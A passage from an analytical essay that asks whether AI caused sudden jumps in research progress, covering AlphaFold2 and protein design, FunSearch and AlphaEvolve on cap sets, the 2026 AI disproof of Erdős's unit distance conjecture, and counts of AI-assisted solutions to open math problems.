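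This archive made AlphaFold2 possible, but it can't explain why the jump came when it did. Every group could use it, and AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that new structures weren't appearing at an increasing rate. Sequence databases were growing faster, but they helped all the programs that looked for related mutations. The stored data allowed a better method to make rapid progress, and the jump was sudden because of that method.

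Many of the ideas behind AlphaFold came from academic groups. Xu's group had shown the value of neural networks and predicted distances, and AlQuraishi had built a program that trained all the way from sequence to structure. Hou, Wu and colleagues credit distance prediction and deep learning for their third place at CASP13 (*Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, 2019). AlQuraishi thinks Xu's distances combined with Zhang's folding software might have rivalled AlphaFold. The two groups worked separately and largely in secret between contests, so without DeepMind this combination might not have appeared until CASP14.

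DeepMind put specialists in proteins and machine learning on one team that shared results constantly. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering. AlphaFold 2 required much more than combining published methods, and its abstract listed 18 joint first authors.

Computing power seems to have mattered less. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 128 of Google's TPU chips for several weeks, which is a lot for a university but far fewer than the 5,000 that generated AlphaZero's games. In July 2021 David Baker's academic group released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy. The group did this within eight months of CASP14, starting with little more than the outline of the method that DeepMind presented there, so the main obstacle had probably been the design of the network.

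Progress also looked more abrupt because outsiders saw DeepMind's results only in 2018 and 2020, with nothing in between.

Programs still depend heavily on the stored data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it.

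### Catching up, and the problems that remain

DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code in July 2021 and did not enter CASP15 the following year. By then, predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. Most of the leading groups at CASP15 built on AlphaFold2, so the time they took to catch up is weak evidence of how long they would have needed to invent it.

Progress then shifted to predicting the structures of complexes, in which several proteins fit together. At CASP14, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only small gains for complexes. At CASP15, the organisers' score for predicted contacts between the proteins in a complex almost doubled, as groups adapted AlphaFold2 to the task. Gains at CASP16 in 2024 were smaller. That year DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. In February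 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that a newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins bind small molecules.

The seventeenth CASP conference took place in Rome in November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the resulting structures. Rankings alone don't show how much accuracy has improved since 2024, but the method appears to be a refinement of existing programs rather than another change on the scale of AlphaFold2.

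The structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, remains much harder to predict than that of proteins. The best RNA predictions at CASP15 came from groups that relied on older methods and expert judgement instead of deep learning. At CASP16, accurate predictions still depended largely on having a similar known structure. A shortage of RNA data is a likely reason, since about 95 percent of entries in the Protein Data Bank are proteins.

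Motion is hard to predict for a related reason. Many proteins change shape as they work, but most of the archive consists of static structures. AlphaFold2 usually predicts one default shape, which may not be the shape a protein takes when it binds a drug. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

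Groups outside DeepMind now do much of this work. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* on an open-source atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2. By August, DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely done what its makers built it to do and that outside researchers were already developing it further.

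### A jump in the supply of structures

The clearest jump in this field is in the number of proteins with any available structure. Biologists had determined about 150,000 unique structures by experiment in half a century. DeepMind then released 365,000 predictions in July 2021, another 560,000 that December, and more than 200 million in July 2022.

Hill and Stein's main sample contains 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, or about 8,500 a year. At that rate, 200 million structures would take more than 23,000 years. If the archive instead grew by 10 percent a year, the rate that Hill and Stein give for all its entries, going from 150,000 to 200 million would take

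$$\frac{\ln(200{,}000{,}000 / 150{,}000)}{\ln 1.1} \approx 75 \text{ years}$$

Discarding nine-tenths of the predictions as unreliable would still leave an exponential estimate of about 51 years, so the jump exceeds ten years under either trend.

But this metric counts a predicted structure as equal to an experimental one, and it ignores the rougher models that people could already make from related proteins. Of the more than 570,000 proteins in the curated set that Hill and Stein studied, only about 7 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2, but 40 percent had a close relative with one. For proteins with such a relative, the predictions added less than the raw count suggests.

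### Effects in the laboratory

Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept producing experimental structures at a steady rate after AlphaFold2's release. Old projects explain only part of this output, because near the end of the period more than 60 percent of new deposits used measurements that researchers had made after the release. Laboratories also did not shift toward proteins on which AlphaFold2 was less confident.

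AlphaFold2 did change how researchers solved protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is easier if they can start from a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold2, researchers used molecular replacement for just under half of the X-ray structures that had no detectable similarity to a solved protein. That share then rose by 21 percentage points. The timing and the researchers' records point to AlphaFold2 as the cause. By early 2024, researchers reported starting from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the molecular-replacement structures that had no close experimental relative.

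Research that uses protein structures also changed after AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure in 2017 with those that did. Excluding papers about structures themselves, the number of papers on the first group rose by about 23 percent relative to the second. Interest in the first group had already been growing slightly faster, which may explain part of the rise, but some increase remained after the researchers adjusted for that trend.

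For example, the biologist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells recognise each other in zebrafish. AlphaFold2 provided a structure for Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody had known. This led Pauli's team to hypothesise that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to recognise a protein on the egg. The team still had to test this in the laboratory, where experiments confirmed it.

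Innovation Growth Lab (2025), an innovation policy research group, looked for wider effects in 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, highlights the finding that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total if the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold2 were already more productive, or if they moved from familiar proteins to novel ones. The 40 percent is an association among users, so it doesn't measure how much experimental biology as a whole sped up. Innovation Growth Lab describes the effects on patents and clinical articles as moderate and mixed.

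Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug development, which they measured by counting tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect on the proteins that had lacked structures. Much of this testing also happens inside companies that never publish it. Later stages take years longer. As of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large final tests before approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

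### Designing new proteins

Protein design reverses structure prediction by starting with a desired shape or function and looking for a sequence that will produce it. One common task is to design a small protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a receptor involved in a disease.

The largest reported improvement in this task came from RFdiffusion, a specialised program that Baker's group published in 2023. It begins with randomly placed amino acids and gradually rearranges them into a plausible protein. About 19 percent of its tested designs bound their targets, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's previous method on the same targets. This may well have been a discontinuity, but there is no long, consistent series of success rates from which to calculate its size in years.

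In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that general-purpose models designed using reasoning and code. According to ifeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binding proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino acid sequences for these shapes and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound, including at least one for each target.

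That is lower than RFdiffusion's 19 percent, although the two experiments used different targets, so the comparison is imprecise. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which makes it hard to say how much of the success was its own. The result is some evidence of a gain in generality, since a model that people also use for writing and programming could do part of a job that had required specialised software, but it is no evidence of a jump in the success rate of protein design.

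GPT-6 models had higher success rates when they modified existing proteins. In one experiment they rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70 percent) bound their targets. In another, 179 of 272 altered fragments of five therapeutic antibodies (66 percent) still bound. These rates aren't comparable with the 10.9 percent for new binders because both tasks start from proteins that already work.

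OpenAI's newest internal model may be better at designing protein shapes. On MotifBench, a computer test of building proteins around a specified fragment, 43.7 percent of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. ifeng notes that laboratory tests have not yet confirmed this advantage.

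## Combinatorics: from automated search to the unit distance proof

Problems in combinatorics often concern how large a collection can be before a certain pattern must appear in it, or how many times a pattern can appear. Even well before AI, the best known answers tended to stay the same for years and then improve a lot when someone found a new argument. From 2023, AI programs that searched for better examples improved many answers, usually by a little. The disproof of Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was a much bigger step, although number theorists already had all the tools it used.

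### Cap sets: a jump without AI

A cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line. The grid can have any number of dimensions, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic wraps around, so 3 counts as 0. Three different points *x*, *y* and *z* are in a line when *x* + *y* + *z* = 0 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

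Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6 (Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch, *Greedy capsets*, 2025). Beyond that, they study how fast it grows, by trying to find the number *c* for which the largest cap set in *n* dimensions has roughly *c*ⁿ points. This number is at least 2, because the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, and at most 3, because the whole grid has 3ⁿ points.

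For decades the upper bound improved only slightly. In 1995 Roy Meshulam proved that a cap set has at most 2 × 3ⁿ/*n* points, and in 2012 Michael Bateman and Nets Katz replaced the *n* in the denominator with a slightly higher power of *n*. Neither result brought the upper bound on *c* below 3. In 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new way to apply polynomials to a similar problem. Within weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used it to prove that *c* is at most 2.756.

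The proof is short, especially in a version that the mathematician Terence Tao published soon afterwards. For three points of a cap set *A*, define

$$F(x,y,z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(x_i+y_i+z_i)^2\right)$$

With arithmetic that wraps round at 3, *F* is 1 when *x* + *y* + *z* = 0 and 0 otherwise. Within a cap set *A*, that sum is zero only when all three points are the same, so a table of *F*'s values has 1s along its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Building such a table requires adding up at least |*A*| simple pieces, each a function of one point times a function of the other two.

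But *F* has degree 2*n*, so in every term at least one of the three points contributes degree 2*n*/3 or less. Grouping the terms by that point builds *F* from at most 3*M* pieces. Here *M* is the number of products of *n* variables in which each exponent is 0, 1 or 2 and the total degree is at most 2*n*/3. The cap set therefore has at most 3*M* points, and

$$M \le \left(\min_{0<t<1}\frac{1+t+t^2}{t^{2/3}}\right)^n \approx 2.7551^n$$

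In 1,000 dimensions, Meshulam's bound is more than 10³³ times as large as this one. The jump still can't be measured in years of earlier progress, because the upper bound on *c* had stayed at 3 until then.

### FunSearch: a language model with a scorer

Lower bounds on *c* come from building large cap sets. Copies of a cap set with *s* points in *d* dimensions combine into cap sets in higher dimensions, which shows that *c* is at least *s*^(1/*d*). More complicated ways of combining small sets give better bounds.

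In December 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, which used a language model to look for larger cap sets. It doesn't search for the set itself but for a program that outputs one:

1. People write a program that goes through the grid points in order of priority and adds each point that doesn't complete a line. They leave the rule for setting priorities blank.
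2. A language model writes many versions of the rule.
3. A scorer runs each version and records how many points the resulting cap set has.
4. The system puts the best versions into the next prompt, and the model writes variations on them.

The scorer verifies each attempt, so the search can succeed even if the model is wrong nearly every time. If each attempt has a chance *p* of beating the record, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in 100,000, at least one of a million attempts will almost certainly beat the record, and each failure uses only a little computing time.

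Searching for programs also makes the search much smaller. In dimension 8 there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 points, according to *X-evolve* (2025), but a few lines of code can describe a very regular set. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports that all its FunSearch experiments cost about $10, and that larger language models did not seem to help. It also notes that a program evolved for one problem size usually does badly at others.

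FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496. It also raised the lower bound on the growth constant *c* to 2.2202, which *X-evolve* calls the largest improvement in 20 years. *X-evolve*, a later system of the same kind, added only 0.0001. In November 2026, Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* made a much larger gain with a new recursive construction.

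| Year | Lower bound on *c* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| 2023 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | *X-evolve* |
| 2025 or 2026 | 2.2217 | Naslund |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu |

FunSearch's gain of 0.0022 equaled about 60 years of progress at the rate between 2004 and Tyrrell's result, but only about 8 years at the rate since 1994, so it is not a robust discontinuity. It closed just 0.4 percent of the gap between the lower and upper bounds. It also wasn't the first gain by computer search. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that Tyrrell had used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions.

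Other mathematicians have used FunSearch's cap set. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) builds a cap set of 1,104 points in dimension 9, beating the previous record of 1,082. Its three layers have 512, 80 and 512 points, and both outer layers are equivalent to FunSearch's set.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses the company's Gemini models to write and improve programs that can be hundreds of lines long. In 2025 Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that it slightly improved the best result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve took a day or two on each, and the people running it weren't experts in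 many of the areas.

This is a large gain in speed, but it came from small steps on many problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the team's paper, explains that AlphaEvolve looks for high-scoring examples. AlphaEvolve doesn't prove bounds that hold for every possible example, so it could not have found the 2016 cap set proof.

A search can also get stuck. One of the 2025 problems is to find the largest region of a square, with opposite edges joined, whose points can be removed one at a time so that no point is midway between two remaining points when it is removed. The best known region covered 7/24 of the square, or about 0.2917. AlphaEvolve found many regions of about that size but none larger. Elsholtz and Roth (2026), in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, then constructed one that covers 0.2943 of the square. They gained more from a general argument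 that turns a good region in one dimension into a better one in the next.

AlphaEvolve's most surprising result in combinatorics led mathematicians to a structure they weren't looking for. Five mathematicians, including Ellenberg, were studying ways to shuffle a deck of cards and wanted pairs of orderings that scored high on a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of 2, the program simplified to about five lines. The mathematicians then worked out that the orderings between each pair formed a huge high-dimensional cube. One of them, Geordie Williamson, told Quanta Magazine that this structure had been in front of them for 50 years. There is no earlier record of such cubes for comparison, so the result is evidence of a discovery but not of a measurable jump.

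### From examples to proofs

A scorer can rank cap sets by size but has no similar way to rank incomplete proofs. Progress on proofs came instead from reasoning models, with people or other programs checking their work. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always reaches the best value. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu checked each one, kept the correct steps and put them into the next prompt. A simplified version took about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

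Erdős problems soon became a popular test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued more than 1,200 of these questions by Erdős at erdosproblems.com. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little progress when the prompt described a problem as unsolved, so Barreto and Price wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier than they were.

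On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved without help and before any person. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, so the new proof, though correct, added nothing to what mathematicians knew.

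By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic. Price had also developed a simpler check, in which he gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asked it to look for errors, and repeated this until the solution seemed correct.

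Problem 1196 was harder. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. For a primitive set whose members are all at least *x*, the question is whether the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* can exceed 1 by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. 张 (2026), in *接连破解经典难题，AI正深度融入数学研究核心环节*, relays a report in Nature that leading mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 60 years until Price solved it with ChatGPT's help. In May 2026 Price and Barreto published the solution with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and other mathematicians.

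### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with a carefully chosen spacing does better, with about

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that nothing does substantially better, so that the number of pairs never exceeds *n*^(1+*o*(1)), where *o*(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero.

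Erdős also proved that there are never more than about *n*^(3/2) pairs, because two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this bound to *n*^(4/3). Neither exponent changed for the next 42 years.

The unit distance problem was famous. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains comments by nine mathematicians and a simplified proof. In it, Noga Alon writes that probably everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. In 1982, Erdős offered $300 for an answer, and he later offered $500. On 16 April 2026, Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were easy.

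On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had refuted the conjecture. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model generated the proof in one attempt. People then used another OpenAI tool to improve the presentation, and outside mathematicians checked the argument.

### Why the square grid was hard to beat

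Erdős's grid is easier to generalise if each point is treated as a Gaussian integer, a number *a* + *bi* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The squared distance between two such points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers can be written as such a sum in several ways. For example, 1,105, or 5 × 13 × 17, equals 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Because the two numbers in each sum can be swapped and either can be negative, a point well inside a large grid has 32 neighbours at distance √1,105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1,105 turns all those distances into 1.

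Multiplying by another prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid must grow to fit the longer distances. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

The Gaussian integers belong to the simplest of a large family of number systems called number fields. A field's degree is roughly how many ordinary numbers it takes to specify one of its members, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, uses a rough calculation to explain why a higher degree can help. Suppose the field has degree *D* and the construction uses *t* ordinary primes of size about *T*. Each prime can split into as many as *D* factors, which form *D*/2 pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives

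$$\text{neighbours per point} \approx 2^{Dt/2}, \qquad n \approx T^{Dt/2}$$

so each point has about *n*^(log 2/log *T*) neighbours. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. There are only so many small primes, so *T* had to grow and the exponent sank towards zero. The OpenAI model did the opposite. It kept the same primes and let the degree grow, so *T* and the exponent stayed fixed.

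Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, shows that in any fixed field, Erdős's method gives essentially the same bound as the ordinary grid. Someone who tried a field of degree 4 and then one of degree 6 would therefore see no improvement and have little reason to go on.

### How the counterexample works

Tao's estimate leaves out a serious difficulty, which is that numbers in most number fields don't factor into primes in only one way. A quantity called the class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails. If it grows too fast with the degree, it cancels the gain from having more factors. The proof therefore needs an endless supply of fields in which the class number stays under control. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues works as follows:

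1. Choose a field of degree 2*f* from an infinite tower of larger and larger fields. In every field of the tower, one ordinary prime, such as 101, splits completely. The discriminant, which measures how thinly a field's integers are spread, grows by no more than a fixed factor for each extra degree. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s guarantees that such towers exist.
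2. Multiply the factors of 101 together in many combinations. There are far more combinations than classes, so many combinations must share a class. Comparing those produces a huge number of members of the field whose absolute value is exactly 1.
3. Represent every member of the field by *f* complex coordinates. In fields of this type, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them.
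4. Collect the points of a suitable lattice whose coordinates all lie within a distance *R* of zero. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 moves every coordinate by exactly 1, so any point within *R* − 1 of zero stays in the collection.
5. Keep one coordinate of each point and discard the rest. This gives a set of points in the plane, and every move in step 4 becomes a pair at distance 1.

The set has at most *B*ᶠ points, and twice the number of unit distances is at least *A*ᶠ, where *A* and *B* don't depend on *f*. With enough numbers from step 2, *A* is greater than *B*, and the exponent is at least about

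$$\frac{\log A}{\log B} > 1$$

however large *f* becomes. That refutes the conjecture, which allowed only an excess that shrinks to zero. In Alon and colleagues' example the excess is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is minute but fixed.

The model's own proof was more complicated. According to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, it used towers built from steps of degree 3 and a set of split primes. Victor Wang suggested steps of degree 2, and Sawin saw that a single prime was enough.

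OpenAI also published an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, notes that the model spends most of it looking for a counterexample, and runs quickly through ideas from many areas before settling on this one. Early on, it considers combining many copies of a good point set but rejects the idea because the copies would dilute the gain. It later writes, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

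### Improvements within a week

OpenAI's announcement already mentioned a stronger version by Sawin. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step of the proof and raised the exponent to 1.014. According to the *Erdős unit distance exponent* page, an online record of the bounds, a contributor used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on 21 May to choose better sets of primes for Sawin's argument and reached 1.0318. Others then improved the argument itself, and by about 25 May Eric Naslund, also working with ChatGPT, had reached 1.0358. Tao still gave that figure in July.

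The record was then about 11 percent of the way from 1 to the upper bound of 4/3. Sawin also showed that this method can't get past about 1.243, so closing the gap would take another idea. As with the cap set bound of 2016, the jump can't be measured in years of progress.

The new sets contain more unit distances than Erdős's grid only when *n* is enormous. In Tao's account, the excess in Erdős's exponent is about 0.69/log log *n*, which shrinks so slowly that, ignoring constant factors, it falls below 0.0358 only when *n* has more than 100 million digits. The result changed what mathematicians believe about the problem, but the sets that show the difference are too large for anyone to draw.

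Smaller improvements on the grid were also possible. Anthropic's Mythos model helped find a construction that needs less number theory and gives *n*^(1+*c*/log log log *n*) pairs, more than Erdős's grid but fewer than OpenAI's. Tao suggests that someone could have found this construction first and then improved it into OpenAI's. The same progress would then have looked less abrupt.

### The sum-product conjecture

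The technique soon spread to another of Erdős's conjectures. Take a set *A* of numbers and form every sum and every product of two members. For {1, 2, 3, 4} there are 7 different sums and 9 products, while for {1, 2, 4, 8} there are 10 sums and 7 products. The sum-product conjecture holds that a large set can't keep both counts small:

$$\max(|A+A|, |AA|) \ge |A|^{2-o(1)}$$

Before the end of May, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed sets *A* of real numbers for which the number of sums and the number of products both stay below |*A*|^(2−*c*), for a fixed *c* > 0. Each element of *A* is a product *up*, where *p* comes from a box of integers in a high-degree field, which keeps the sums few, and *u* comes from a dense multiplicative set in the same field, which keeps the products few. They estimate that *c* is at least 0.00000087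 and expect that others can improve this bound.

The four mathematicians did almost all the work on their proof themselves. The OpenAI result inspired them to try high-degree fields, and they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on. The model contributed one short lemma, which replaced a more complicated result. A jump caused by AI can therefore speed up work that people do themselves, by showing them which approach to try.

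The original conjecture for whole numbers is still open, and this technique is unlikely to settle it. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proves that such sets never violate the conjecture if they all come from one fixed field.

Later results used the same idea in other areas. *Power loss for the local Mizohata--Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026) applies it to a question in analysis. In *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), a person had the idea of using a high-degree field to improve an exponent from about 0.811 to 0.8. GPT-5.6 Pro then supplied a different lattice, which lowered the exponent to 2/3, the best possible value.

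### New idea or known tool?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation. He added, "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Jacob Tsimerman said he would accept it for any journal. OpenAI had asked both for comments, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the company. But the other mathematicians' comments were also highly favourable.

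Gowers was nevertheless relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He had at first thought it had proved Erdős right, which he believed would have required a major new idea. He judges a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert might need a few more, but Gowers thinks the list would still be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related problem, on how few different distances a set of points can have, would need a much longer list.

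The individual tools were already known. Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument similar to step 2 to study class numbers. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with infinitely many split primes, which is more than the proof needs. Other researchers had used lattices from such towers to design codes and pack spheres. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

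But choosing how to combine these tools was difficult. Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but called that "a very scary dynamic" because there are so many choices and such attempts often fail. In his view, AI may have an advantage because it can explore unpromising approaches for longer without being overwhelmed. Shankar goes further and credits the model with an original and ingenious idea.

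The evidence suggests that the unit distance proof applied a known tool to a distant field, with one new choice that made it work there. That doesn't make the result minor, since human breakthroughs can look much the same. For example, the 2016 cap set proof used only elementary facts about polynomials. Daniel Litt compares the unit distance proof to short, clever solutions that people found without AI for two other well-known problems, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture.

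Bloom explains the long delay by listing what a mathematician would have had to do: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about infinite towers to see that suitable ones exist. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A language model trained on both subjects already has the background knowledge and can try an unlikely approach with little effort.

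A second AI system later reached the same central design. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, passing on partial results and failed attempts. The system's developers already knew that a counterexample existed, so this is weaker evidence than the original discovery, but it suggests that more than one company's models could find the approach.

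Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians would also have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and asked them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to assemble number theorists to work on a plane geometry conjecture that most experts expected to be proved. Wood also warns that the announcement omits how often AI has produced a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong.

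## Counting the open problems solved in 2026

The unit distance proof was one result in one branch of mathematics. To find out whether mathematics as a whole jumped, we need to count solved problems over time and account for some mattering far more than others. The number of problems that AI helped to solve doubled every six or seven weeks from late 2025 to August 2026. The solved problems also became more important, and in November a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is less clear how often AI fails, and mathematicians don't yet understand most of the new proofs.

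### Counts up to August 2026

Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems gives a rough baseline. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 of its problems were changed to "solved", or between five and six a month. In some of these cases, someone had noticed that a solution already existed. Google's Gemini later found another existing solution, in a remark in a 1981 paper that had unintentionally settled Problem 1089.

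*AI for mathematics* (2026) reports that around 50 Erdős problems had been solved with the help of AI by late March 2026. VibeMathed, an online catalogue of AI contributions to all branches of mathematics, lists only 14 contributions for 2025. If both counts are right, at least 36 of the 50 problems were solved in the first three months of 2026. That is about 12 a month from AI-assisted work alone, twice the earlier rate from all sources.

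VibeMathed's totals were 1 in July 2025, 14 by the end of the year, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by mid-year and 510 by 9 August.

| Period | New contributions | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July to December 2025 | 14 | 3 |
| January to March 2026 | 52 | 17 |
| April to June 2026 | 192 | 64 |
| 1 July to 9 August 2026 | 252 | 190 |

The monthly rate of solved problems rose in every period, doubling about every 1.5 months between the middle of each period and the middle of the next. If a single new model had caused a step, the rate would have risen once and then levelled off. The growth was steep but fairly smooth, and it broke from the trend before 2025, when AI solved almost no open problems.

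The record may exaggerate the growth, because VibeMathed seems to have opened around 20 July 2026. Its compilers had to search for earlier results, while people could submit later ones as they happened. If the compilers missed half of the contributions from April to June, the true rate for those months was 128, and the rise to 190 was a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. They probably missed fewer than that, since they consider the record complete from November 2025 and imported many entries from Terence Tao's existing public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. But some of the growth must reflect more people trying, and counting solutions doesn't show how much came from that and how much from better AI.

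A count also gives every problem equal weight. VibeMathed therefore scores how much mathematicians cared about each problem before it was solved, with 10 for a typical Erdős problem and 100 for the Riemann hypothesis. The scores are rough and partly automatic, but the highest score among solved problems rose quickly, from 40 in May, for the unit distance conjecture, to 55 on 10 July, when GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Under this conjecture, every network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a set of loops that covers each link exactly twice.

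Later that month it reached 65, for the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if it passes a simple test from calculus. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

In August, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős problems. Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarised the release four days later.

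| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a released result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% of 372 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of 372 |
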